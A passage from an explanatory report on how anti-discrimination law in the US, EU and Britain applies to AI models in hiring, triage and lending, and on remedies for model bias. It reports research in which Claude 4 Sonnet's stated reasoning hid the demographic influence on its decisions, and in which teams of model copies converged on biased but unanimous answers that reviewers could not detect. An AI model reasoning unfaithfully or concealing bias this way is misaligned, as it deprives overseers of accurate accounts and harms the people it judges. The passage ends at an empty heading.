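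For these uses, an agency must test the system before deployment and write an impact assessment that covers possible effects on civil rights. It must then monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer people a way to appeal and seek feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply unless they have a waiver. They also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses.

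M-25-21 replaced a 2024 memorandum that instructed agencies to look for algorithmic discrimination and reduce it. The new memorandum has no equivalent instruction to compare demographic groups. An agency could plausibly claim to have complied after testing only a triage model's overall accuracy and writing briefly about civil rights.

An agency avoids all these duties if it decides that a tool is not high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs made that decision about the chat tools its clinicians use.

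### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first broad state law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024, delayed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The 2024 Act, Senate Bill 24-205, listed veteran status as a protected characteristic. Its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), has no such list and leaves discrimination to existing state law. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

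| Duty of an organisation using the tool | 2024 Act, never in effect | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No separate duty |
| Assess the tool's impact | At least yearly | No |
| Report discrimination it finds to the state | Yes | No |
| Tell people before the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Explain an adverse decision | Main reasons and the tool's role | The decision and the tool's role |
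| Offer human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

The new law covers tools that "materially influence" decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance, health care or public services. To count as a material influence, a tool's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. A public notice or a link close to the application is enough to tell people about the tool in advance.

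If an employer in Denver rejects an applicant after a model scores her résumé 6 out of 10, the employer must describe in plain language, within 30 days, the decision and the model's part in it. It must also explain how she can find out the tool's name, version and developer, and what kinds of personal data it used. She can correct a wrong employment date but not the score, because the right to correction excludes opinions, predictions and scores.

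She can also ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the power to overturn the decision, must look at the original evidence and must not simply default to the model's output. If employers follow these rules, the review is a much better safeguard than a recruiter glancing at a score. However, the condition that review be "commercially reasonable" could let an employer with 10,000 rejected applicants avoid providing it.

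None of this would show the applicant a disparity, because she sees only her own case and the employer doesn't have to tell her that the same résumé scores 7 under another name. The 2024 Act would have required the employer to look for such differences. That might not have helped her directly, because employers would have given their assessments to the attorney general on request, not to applicants. But employers that have to look for disparities are more likely to find and fix them.

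The 2026 Act also requires developers to describe the tool's known limitations to their customers, but a developer that never tests for disparities will have no known disparities to describe.

Many of the models in the medical and social care audits fall outside the new law:

- It exempts most health providers and insurers, except when they make employment decisions. A hospital has to give patients only a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, with fuller disclosures if a tool helps to decide who gets financial assistance.
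- It exempts medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees.
- It excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review. Gemma's unequal summaries of men's and women's care records would probably qualify for this exclusion.

General chatbots are exempt if nobody intends them for such decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way. If a recruiter pastes résumés into one and asks for a ranking, her employer probably loses that exemption.

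Lenders can mostly rely on the notices that federal credit law already requires. Those notices must give specific reasons for a denial, so a lender could not pass on the unexplained "Other" that Mistral often gave in the audit by Agarwal and colleagues.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving the organisation 60 days to fix the problem. Applicants can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination law. The 2026 Act divides fault between the developer and the organisation that used the tool, and it voids contract terms that would shift the cost of one party's discrimination to the other. That could matter in a case like *Mobley*, where the vendor and its customers can each blame the other. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January, and the National Law Review warns that they may arrive close to that date.

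### Illinois, California, Texas and New York City

The other main state and city laws differ most in whether an unintended effect is enough to break them.

| Law | In force since | What it forbids | Testing | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 3773 | January 2026 | Employers' use of AI with a discriminatory effect | Not required | Applicants and employees |
| California employment rules | October 2025 | Discrimination through automated tools, intended or not | Not required, but counts as evidence | Not required by these rules |
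| Texas HB 149 | January 2026 | AI developed or used with intent to discriminate | Not required, but can support a defence | Patients and users of government AI |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Use of a covered hiring tool without an audit | Independent audit every year | Applicants, 10 business days ahead |

In Illinois or California, an applicant rejected by the hiring tool that penalised gaps in employment could use its unequal selection rates to start a discrimination claim, even though the federal commission would no longer investigate. In Texas, those rates would not be enough, because under the state's statute a disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent. Illinois also forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic.

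In New York City, the employer would have to publish the ratio of the two rates, 0.75, if the groups differed by race or sex. It could keep using the tool, because the city's law sets no minimum ratio. The published figure might help an applicant who sues under another law.

New York's audit also has large gaps. It covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, on which Mobley bases several of his claims. It compares only selection rates, which can hide unequal treatment of identical applicants. The city's rules apply only if the tool's score is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion, or overrides a human decision. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several may conclude that it doesn't need an audit.

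California gives employers the best reason to test voluntarily. Its rules make the quality, recency and results of an employer's bias testing, and the employer's response to the results, relevant to a discrimination claim, so an employer that tested carefully and fixed a problem is in a better position than one that never tested. Federal law can discourage testing, because the results may show what the employer knew. California also requires employers to keep data from these tools for four years, which would let an expert reconstruct selection rates long after the decisions.

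### Could federal law override these rules?

Executive Order 14281 asked the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose disparate-impact liability. A second order, in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Neither order can override a state law by itself. That takes an Act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. As of December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a law that overrides any of these state rules.

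Existing federal statutes mostly allow state laws like these. Title VII preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. The administration could argue that Illinois's law falls under this exception because it presses employers to adjust their results by race. But Title VII itself imposes disparate-impact liability, so it would be odd to read it as forbidding Illinois to do the same. The argument is weaker still against notice and human review requirements, which don't make employers consider anyone's race. In health care, the Section 1557 regulations expressly allow state and local laws that give patients more protection.

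## How do European and British equality laws apply?

In the EU and Britain, someone who shows that she was treated worse because of her race or sex doesn't have to prove that anyone intended it. So a paired test is stronger evidence there than in the United States, where a comparable claim usually requires proof of intent. But in health care, EU directives cover only race and sex, while British law covers most protected characteristics in both hospitals and workplaces.

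### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that liability for direct sex discrimination doesn't depend on fault. A Dutch training centre had turned down its preferred candidate because she was pregnant and its insurer wouldn't cover the cost of her absence. The court found that this was direct sex discrimination. Britain's highest court took a similar approach that year in *James v Eastleigh Borough Council*. The council let people over the state pension age swim free. That age was 60 for women and 65 for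 men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The council meant to help pensioners, but it had still discriminated directly because the pension age differed by sex.

An organisation can rarely justify direct discrimination. For race, the exceptions are genuine job requirements and measures to make up for a group's disadvantages. However, an employer can justify direct discrimination based on age.

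If a French hospital's triage model rates a man with chest pain as less urgent when his note describes him as Black, this is probably direct discrimination, even if nobody at the hospital knew about the effect. If the model ignores race but gives lower priority to patients without a letter from a family doctor, and Roma patients are less likely to have one, this would be indirect discrimination unless the hospital could show that the letter helps to identify urgent cases and that a less harmful method, such as relying on vital signs, would not work as well.

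In hiring, a tool might score a mechanic's résumé 7 under a German name and 6 under a Turkish one. If the gap persists across many names and repeated runs, it suggests direct discrimination. If the tool deducts a point for career breaks, which more women than men take to raise children, the claim is indirect sex discrimination, and the employer would have to justify the deduction.

Once claimants establish facts that suggest discrimination, the organisation must prove there was none. Its refusal to disclose information can count against it. In the US case *Mobley*, by contrast, the judge let Workday keep its bias tests private.

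### Which traits, and where?

| Trait | EU law in hiring | EU law in health care | Britain's Equality Act 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Race Equality Directive | Race Equality Directive | Both settings |
| Sex | Directive on sex equality at work | Directive on sex equality in goods and services | Both settings |
| Age, disability, religion, sexual orientation | Employment Equality Directive | No directive | Both settings, but only adults for age in health care |
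| Income, homelessness, veteran status | No directive | No directive | Neither setting |

Many of the largest disparities in the medical audits fall outside the EU directives. A hospital would not breach any of them if its model sent gay patients for unnecessary mental health assessments, as models did in the Mount Sinai study. It also would not breach them if its model gave lower priority to patients with a psychiatric history, although the same history could support a disability claim at work. Transgender patients may have more protection than gay patients, because the Court of Justice has treated discrimination over gender reassignment as sex discrimination since *P v S* (1996).

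National laws can go further than EU law. France, for example, also forbids discrimination based on economic vulnerability or place of residence. In 2008 the European Commission proposed a directive to extend protection against discrimination based on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation beyond work, but it needs every member state's agreement and has been stalled for years.

### Electricity meters and proxies

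The main EU case on proxies is *CHEZ* (2015). In a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, an electricity company put the meters on pylons six to seven metres up, where residents could hardly read them. In other districts it put them below two metres. The company cited tampering and illegal connections as the reason. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district and wasn't Roma, complained.

The judgment (Open Society Justice Initiative, 2018) allows people outside an ethnic group to bring a claim if they suffer from a measure aimed at that group. A white resident could therefore challenge a model that lowers the scores of everyone in a mostly Roma neighbourhood.

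The court held that the practice was direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. The Bulgarian court could consider that the company used high meters only in districts known to be mainly Roma, and that it had blamed Roma people for most of the tampering. If the reasons were unrelated to ethnicity, the practice was still likely to be unlawful indirect discrimination. The company had to prove that the tampering existed, not just call it "common knowledge", and that no less restrictive measure would solve the problem. Even then, the harm to residents, most of whom had done nothing wrong, could be disproportionate. The company agreed to move the meters before the Bulgarian court ruled, according to the Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*.

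If a bank gave a model the percentage of minority residents in each applicant's area, as Agarwal and colleagues did in their mortgage test, it would struggle to argue that the input was neutral. If the bank gave the model only a postcode, a claim of indirect discrimination would be more likely, and the bank could try to justify its practice.

Treating people differently based on a proxy for ethnicity may not count as direct discrimination. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a lender asked for extra proof of identity from customers born outside the EU or the European Free Trade Association. According to training slides from ERA, a European law academy, the court found no direct discrimination because a country of birth doesn't correspond to a single ethnic group.

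The court refined this in a case about a Danish housing law that requires plans to reduce the share of public family housing in some deprived areas where more than half the residents are "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025) explains that nationality or country of birth alone can't establish ethnic origin. But a criterion that covers many ethnic groups can still be inseparable from ethnicity, and a law's background documents can help show that it is.

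The Danish ruling could also help people challenge small effects. The court accepted that an increased risk of losing a home can itself be less favourable treatment. An applicant who can't prove that she lost an interview because of a label might argue that a lower chance of getting one is enough. This argument is untested, since the Danish case concerned a law that affected whole neighbourhoods.

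Tone may also matter more in the EU than in the United States. In *CHEZ*, the court counted the "offensive and stigmatising" nature of the high meters as part of the harm, and held that indirect discrimination doesn't require an especially serious disadvantage. Using a chatbot that repeatedly gave condescending replies to patients from one ethnic group might therefore be unlawful even if its advice was correct. A single, slightly colder reply would be a much weaker case than *CHEZ*, where the practice had lasted nearly 25 years.

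### Insurance premiums and group averages

Insurers used to charge men and women different premiums because their average risks differ. The 2004 directive on sex equality in goods and services banned this, but allowed member states to keep exceptions based on accurate statistics. The Court of Justice struck down that option in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), with effect from December 2012.

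The Council, which represents EU governments, had argued that men and women with different risks aren't in comparable situations. The court answered that the directive was based on the premise that they were, so an exception with no end date worked against the directive's purpose. Under the ruling, data about the average woman, even if accurate, don't justify charging an individual woman a different premium, though the ruling doesn't ban statistical reasoning about groups in general.

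Insurers can still use factors that are correlated with sex if those factors affect risk in their own right. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) allow car insurers to use engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but not a driver's height or weight. By the same reasoning, a triage model can use heart rate even if it is correlated with sex, but using occupation mainly to infer a patient's sex would be harder to justify.

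Health care providers have more freedom than insurers to treat men and women differently. According to the directive's preamble, differences in care that result from physical differences between men and women aren't discrimination, because the patients' situations aren't comparable. This clearly allows a model to suggest a pregnancy test only for women.

Wong's test case, the young woman with a headache and blurred vision, is harder. A hospital could argue that her sex makes a less dangerous diagnosis more likely. She could reply that her situation is still comparable to a man's for the purpose of deciding how soon she needs to be seen, and the specialist guidelines described earlier largely support her. A hospital would have more trouble defending DeepSeek's lower urgency ratings for women with chest pain, because a heart attack is an emergency for either sex.

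### Does a biased model discriminate directly or indirectly?

Whether algorithmic bias counts as direct or indirect discrimination decides whether an organisation can try to justify the disparity. Most scholars have treated it as mainly indirect, but Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022) that some common forms may be direct. For example, an algorithm that marks down "women's chess club" treats women worse through a phrase that is hard to separate from sex. Its owner shouldn't be able to escape liability by showing that the algorithm is useful.

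*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, focuses on indirect discrimination. Models often combine many ordinary details into patterns that nobody chose or can easily describe, so the effect on a group may be the only visible evidence of discrimination. The paper proposes a measure called conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the people selected with its share of those rejected, among people who are alike in relevant ways.

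In the earlier example of a hiring tool that penalised gaps in work history, group B made up 43% of those selected and 53% of those rejected. But it made up a third of both the selected and the rejected among applicants with an unbroken work history, and 64% of both among those with a gap. The disparity therefore disappears if the auditor compares only people with similar work histories. That comparison is fair only if the employer can legally justify penalising gaps, which the measure can't show.

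*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) offers two tests for when a model discriminates directly through a proxy. The tests are whether something in the model can stand in for the protected characteristic ("proxy capacity") and whether the model relies on that stand-in ("proxy use").

Experiments by Tonneau and colleagues show how these tests might separate two kinds of disparity. GPT-5.2's salary advice changed with its prediction of a user's race, which looks like both proxy capacity and proxy use. OLMo 2 gave different answers to users who wrote in African American English, but never predicted from the dialect that they were Black. That looks more like indirect discrimination, although a model's stated prediction doesn't reliably show what it represents internally.

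There is little case law to settle the dispute. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo had indirectly discriminated against riders, because its algorithm lowered their rankings for missed shifts whether they were ill, on strike or just absent. According to *Counterfactual fairness*, the court concluded that ignoring these reasons was a deliberate design choice, since the algorithm made allowances for work accidents and platform failures. But Deliveroo's algorithm applied a simple rule to all riders alike. A language model that changes its answer when only the word "Black" changes is a much better candidate for direct discrimination.

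### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties to check for bias before anyone sues. It classifies systems for emergency patient triage and for recruiting or selecting workers as high-risk. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name. The Act calls the organisation that uses the system the deployer (definitions reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

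Providers of high-risk systems must:

- examine their training and testing data for biases that could harm people's health, affect their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them
- manage risks throughout the system's life
- tell deployers, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups
- design the system so that people can oversee and override it

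A company that builds a triage tool on another firm's language model can't inspect most of the training data, so it must rely mainly on testing the output. The Act sets no maximum disparity.

A hospital or employer that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and tell patients or applicants that it helps to make decisions about them. A public hospital must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, but an ordinary private employer does not have to. If a recruiter uses a general chatbot to rank résumés, her employer could become the provider and take on a provider's heavier duties, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose.

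The EU AI Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment, unless they profile people. A vendor might claim this exemption for a tool that summarises care records.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, including triage and recruitment, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For AI in products covered by separate safety laws, such as some medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

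A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027, before the high-risk rules take effect, is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling it to new customers. Changing the underlying language model would probably count as a significant change, so few vendors could rely on this exemption for long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

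Equality law applies throughout the delay. Once the paperwork exists, national equality bodies can obtain it through the authorities that supervise AI products. This could help a claimant who has no access to the model.

### Sensitive data for bias checks

An auditor can run a paired test on invented applicants without using anyone's personal data. But to find out whether a tool selects real Roma applicants less often than others, the auditor has to know which applicants are Roma. EU data protection law restricts the use of data about ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, though not about sex or age. This can make the ban on ethnic discrimination hard to enforce, because organisations can't easily measure the discrimination.

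The AI Act originally gave only providers of high-risk systems permission to use such data to find and correct bias. Article 4a, which the 2026 regulation added, extends this to deployers and to other AI systems and models. It is already in force, so organisations can start checking before the high-risk duties apply. The main conditions are strict:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively.
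- The organisation protects the data, for example by replacing names with codes, and limits who can see them.
- No other party receives or gets access to the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or sooner if the retention period ends.
- It records why it needed the data.

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the Commission had proposed a lower threshold than "strictly necessary", but lawmakers restored the stricter one. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had also asked for the stricter threshold.

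The first condition will often rule out using real data to check whether a model reacts to an ethnic label, because invented cases can test this. The condition should be easier to meet when checking for indirect discrimination. Invented applicants can't show how many Roma applicants have gaps in their work history, so they can't show how much a penalty for gaps disadvantages Roma people as a group.

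The ban on access by other parties could also discourage independent audits, because it isn't clear whether an outside auditor working under the organisation's instructions counts as another party. Article 4a does not require testing by deployers or of systems that aren't high-risk. An employer that wants to test must still get the information it needs, and applicants who disclose their ethnicity may differ from those who don't.

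Since 2018, British law has similarly allowed organisations to use data on race, religion, health or sexual orientation to monitor equality between groups, but not to make decisions about particular people.

### Britain's Equality Act

The Equality Act 2010 applies to employers, service providers and public bodies in England, Wales and Scotland. A gay patient in Manchester could therefore bring a claim under the Act if a model wrongly referred him for a mental health assessment. EU directives wouldn't give him that claim in Madrid.

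Disabled people have a further claim if someone treats them badly because of a consequence of their disability. For example, if a triage model gives a patient lower priority because her disability leads her to visit the emergency department often, she could challenge this without comparing herself with a non-disabled patient. The hospital could still try to justify the lower priority, or show that it didn't know about the disability and couldn't reasonably have known.

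*Automated management digital discrimination and the Equality Act 2010* argues that the Act can deal with much of the discrimination that employers' algorithms cause, but notes a lack of case law directly on the point. One obstacle is *CLFIS v Reynolds* (2015), in which the Court of Appeal held that a manager who makes a decision for innocent reasons doesn't discriminate directly just because a colleague gave him biased information. An employer could argue that a model's score is like the colleague's information. The applicant could answer that the employer applied the score to her as a criterion, like the pension age in *James*, so the recruiter's state of mind doesn't matter. Her answer is strongest when the employer rejects everyone below a fixed score.

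Under the public sector equality duty, public bodies must also have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty applies before anyone has suffered harm, and a body can't pass it to a supplier.

In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied the public sector equality duty to facial recognition. There was no clear evidence that the software was biased, but the police had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether it was. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court held that this didn't excuse the police. It also held that having an officer check every match was not enough to meet the duty.

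UK guidance explains these duties but doesn't add to them. The government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, gives public bodies advice on using AI lawfully and dealing with bias. The Equality and Human Rights Commission has had a guide to AI and the equality duty since 2022.

A council that uses a language model to summarise care records would therefore be unwise to rely only on a social worker's review of each summary. It could breach the duty by never asking whether its model has the gender bias Rickman found in Gemma, even if the model treats men and women equally.

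## Can disparities be reduced, and are the remedies lawful?

Developers and employers can often reduce a disparity, but the easiest remedies are unreliable. Telling a model not to discriminate works in simple tests but can fail when the prompt resembles a real hiring task. Editing a model's internal calculations has worked better, though few hospitals or employers have the access it requires. Human reviewers tend to follow a model's biased recommendations. United States law usually permits remedies that treat every applicant the same way, but not those that adjust scores by race or sex.

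### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Tamkin and colleagues tried several on Claude 2.0, which had favoured women and non-white people and disfavoured older people. They told the model that discrimination was illegal, or that avoiding it was "really" important, with the word repeated up to four times. They also tried saying that a technical quirk had caused the personal details to be included, and asked the model to decide as if it had never seen them. In other prompts, they asked the model to think aloud about avoiding bias before it answered.

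The warning about the law and the request to ignore demographic details worked best, each cutting the average discrimination score to about 0.15. If the comparison person has a 50% chance of a yes, a score of 0.15 means the other person has about a 54% chance. A model could score zero by giving everyone the same answer, so the researchers checked that the new decisions still resembled the old ones, and found a correlation of about 0.92. The questions had no right answers, so this check can't show whether the decisions got better or worse.

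Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still work in more realistic prompts. They gave models real IT résumés under different names, along with one of four instructions against bias. In short prompts, the racial gap in interview rates was about 2 percentage points or less in all four open-weight models. When they added an employer's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the employer was Meta. When gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

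Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description was the cause, but deleting it made little difference. The models' stated reasons also didn't show the influence of demographics. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

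An employer therefore can't assume an instruction that worked in someone else's test will work in its own system. The size of the gaps is less certain to carry over to real screening tools, because most of the prompts lacked the detailed job description such a tool would have, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Removing the person's identity

If a label changes a model's answer, an organisation can delete the label. In *EQUITRIAGE*, deleting the patient's name, age and sex eliminated nearly all of Gemini's flips. Real documents are harder to clean because they often also contain proxies for the deleted details.

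*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could guess a person's ethnicity and gender from a résumé without a name. The researchers wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. The models had F1 scores of at least 0.925 for ethnicity and at least 0.911 for gender. F1 penalises both missed and false identifications and equals 1 when every guess is right.

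Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.97 at inferring ethnicity from candidates' languages alone, but 0.47 at inferring gender. Adding activities, volunteering and hobbies raised the gender score to 0.98. An employer could delete all four kinds of detail, but a candidate who speaks Tamil might then lose credit for a skill that some jobs need.

These details also affected the decisions of the 18 models in the main test. Each model compared every version with the same résumé without the added section. The win rates of the best and worst of the eight groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Chinese men most often ranked first, and Indian candidates did worst. Some gap between the best and worst of eight groups will appear by chance, but the order was similar across models, which chance would not produce.

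The choice of hobbies might explain the disparity, because each group had only five sets of details and a recruiter could have a good reason to like a robotics club. Tan and colleagues partly ruled this out by changing only the stated language. The Chinese version won most often in all four models they tested. Their résumés still relied on strong stereotypes, such as volunteering at a mosque, so a typical résumé would probably reveal less about the applicant's group.

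A college can reveal race too. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network to anonymous résumés, and models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Deleting education would remove the cue, but also much of what an employer wants to know. Hospitals face a similar problem with sex and age, which a doctor often needs for a diagnosis.

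### Changing the model's activations

As a model reads, each of its layers represents every word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks looked for a pattern in those numbers that tracks race and another that tracks gender, then held both at a neutral value. At each layer, they took four steps:

1. They ran the model on prompts from Tamkin and colleagues' dataset and averaged the activations for each group. For race, this gives one average for white people, r₊, and one for Black people, r₋.
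2. They subtracted r₋ from r₊, divided each number by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, u.
3. They measured how far each group's average lies along u and took the midpoint: b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
4. When the model read a new résumé, they moved every activation v to that midpoint: v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

Suppose the white average lies at 6 along the race direction and the Black average at 2, so the midpoint is 4. If one résumé's activation is at 5.5 and another's is at 2.5, the edit moves both to 4 and leaves the rest of each activation unchanged. The researchers applied the edit for race and gender together, at every word and every layer.

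In the realistic hiring prompts, the edit usually cut the gaps to under 1 percentage point and always to under 2.5. Karvonen and Marks built the edit from names in short, invented prompts, but it also reduced the preference for historically Black colleges, which is good evidence that it removes something more general than a reaction to particular names.

The intervention lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, by 0.1 points in Mistral Small, 0.5 in Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B. In simple prompts, where the models had already shown little bias, it changed acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points.

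Karvonen and Marks could edit only open-weight models. An employer that reaches a commercial model through the developer's servers can't change its activations, so it would need the developer to make the edit. The edit also covers only two races, Black and white, and two genders, male and female. A hospital would need to be especially careful with the gender edit, because a model that can't tell whether a patient is a woman might miss an ectopic pregnancy.

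### Do human reviewers correct the model?

Laws and official guidance often rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes. This works only if the reviewer disagrees with the model when it is biased.

In the résumé experiment mentioned earlier, from *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two candidates were white men, two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and one was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to favour one group. The table shows the results for high-status jobs.

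| Simulated AI advice | Advice favouring white candidates | Participants choosing mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards the others | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Only the others | 0% | 9% |

With moderate bias, the participants' choices matched the advice almost exactly. When the bias was total, they resisted only a little. Even participants who called the advice poor largely followed it, and hiring experience made no detectable difference. Participants who took a test of unconscious associations before choosing seemed more likely to pick candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

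The researchers deliberately made the four good candidates equal, so participants could follow the AI's advice without choosing a worse one. The AI never recommended the unqualified man, and the researchers dropped the trials in which someone chose him. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would accept a worse candidate because a model recommended him. It does show what may happen when candidates are close, which is when a small bias in a model's scores has most of its effect.

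Experts also follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. These errors were unrelated to the patients' race or sex, but reviewers who miss them will probably also miss errors caused by bias.

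How a system words its advice may matter. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of calls to a mental health crisis line and chose whether to send medical help or the police. Without AI advice, neither group showed a clear bias. The researchers trained a model to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the model told clinicians what to do, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men.

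When the same model only flagged a "risk of violence", the ratio fell to 1.12 and was no longer significant. The confidence interval ran from 0.76 to 1.65, so the flag might not have helped in this comparison. The results for non-experts, and for Muslim men, show the benefit more clearly. But a flag can also weaken good advice, since non-experts followed an unbiased model's recommendations but showed no significant response to its flags.

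A randomised trial had a more encouraging result, but it tested how consulting GPT-4 affects physicians' decisions. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. The physicians answered four questions, consulted GPT-4 and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman.

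GPT-4's advice in the trial wasn't biased, so the physicians had no bias in it to correct. The trial shows that sound advice doesn't necessarily widen a disparity. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there was no control group of physicians who reconsidered their answers without GPT-4.

A reviewer also sees only one version of each case, so even a careful nurse could approve level 3 for a Black woman without knowing that the model would have given level 2 to a white woman in the same condition.

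### Several models working together

Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a case, hoping that the group will correct individual errors. But discussion can't be expected to remove a bias that all the copies share. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested 20 teams on 120 real emergency cases from the Boston hospital database. There was one team for each combination of five models and four rules about which team members could read each other's answers. Each team had five copies of one model, which answered separately and then revised their answers over two rounds. A final step combined the five answers into one triage level.

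The researchers ran each team three times. In each run, the team assessed every case twice, once with the patient described as Black and once as white. In 57 of the 60 runs, the average triage level was more urgent when the patient was described as Black. In the other three, the averages were equal.

The teams' average gaps were small, between 0.02 and 0.07 of a triage level, and the decision changed in only about 4% to 13% of pairs. Wang and colleagues ran no significance tests, and the 60 runs reused the same 120 cases, so they aren't independent confirmations. But the direction was very consistent. The Llama teams rated the Black patient as more urgent in every pair where the decision changed.

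One case shows how a team of models can reach agreement without removing the disparity. A 47-year-old man has a fever two days after a procedure and has survived a cardiac arrest. When the note describes him as white, all five copies of Qwen3 assign level 3 throughout. When it describes him as Black, three assign level 2 and two assign level 3, but the two switch to level 2 after one round of discussion. Each record shows a unanimous team and a defensible answer, so a reviewer would see the disparity only by comparing the two.

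Every part of the system can therefore pass checks on accuracy and plausibility. Wang and colleagues go further and argue that testing each model alone can't certify a team. Their results support this less well, because the single models already favoured the Black version before any discussion, so a paired test would have caught the problem. But a team could still fail where its members pass. If an auditor accepted gaps of up to 0.05 levels, the copies of Qwen3 in one team would have passed when they answered separately, with a gap of 0.033, but the team would have failed, with a gap of 0.064.

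That increase could be noise. Mistral's gap ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across its four teams even before any discussion, when the rules about who could read what hadn't yet taken effect. The experiment is therefore too noisy to show which team structures make a disparity worse, but it is a good reason to run the paired test on the whole system.

Most of the remedies failed. Telling the final step to ignore race, or hiding the patient's race from it, changed the gap by at most about 0.02, because the five answers that step combined already differed by race. Warning every copy of the model about stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of 20 teams.

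Wang and colleagues recommend giving each copy of a model a different version of the patient's note, with the race given as white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, or left out. The copies then make one decision together for all versions, so the stated race can't change it. When all the copies could read each other's answers, the remaining gap between the answers for the Black and white versions shrank by 67% to 94%. But giving every copy the note without a stated race removed the gap, with almost the same accuracy. Using different versions might help when other details reveal race, but the experiment didn't test that.

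### Can a correction be disparate treatment?

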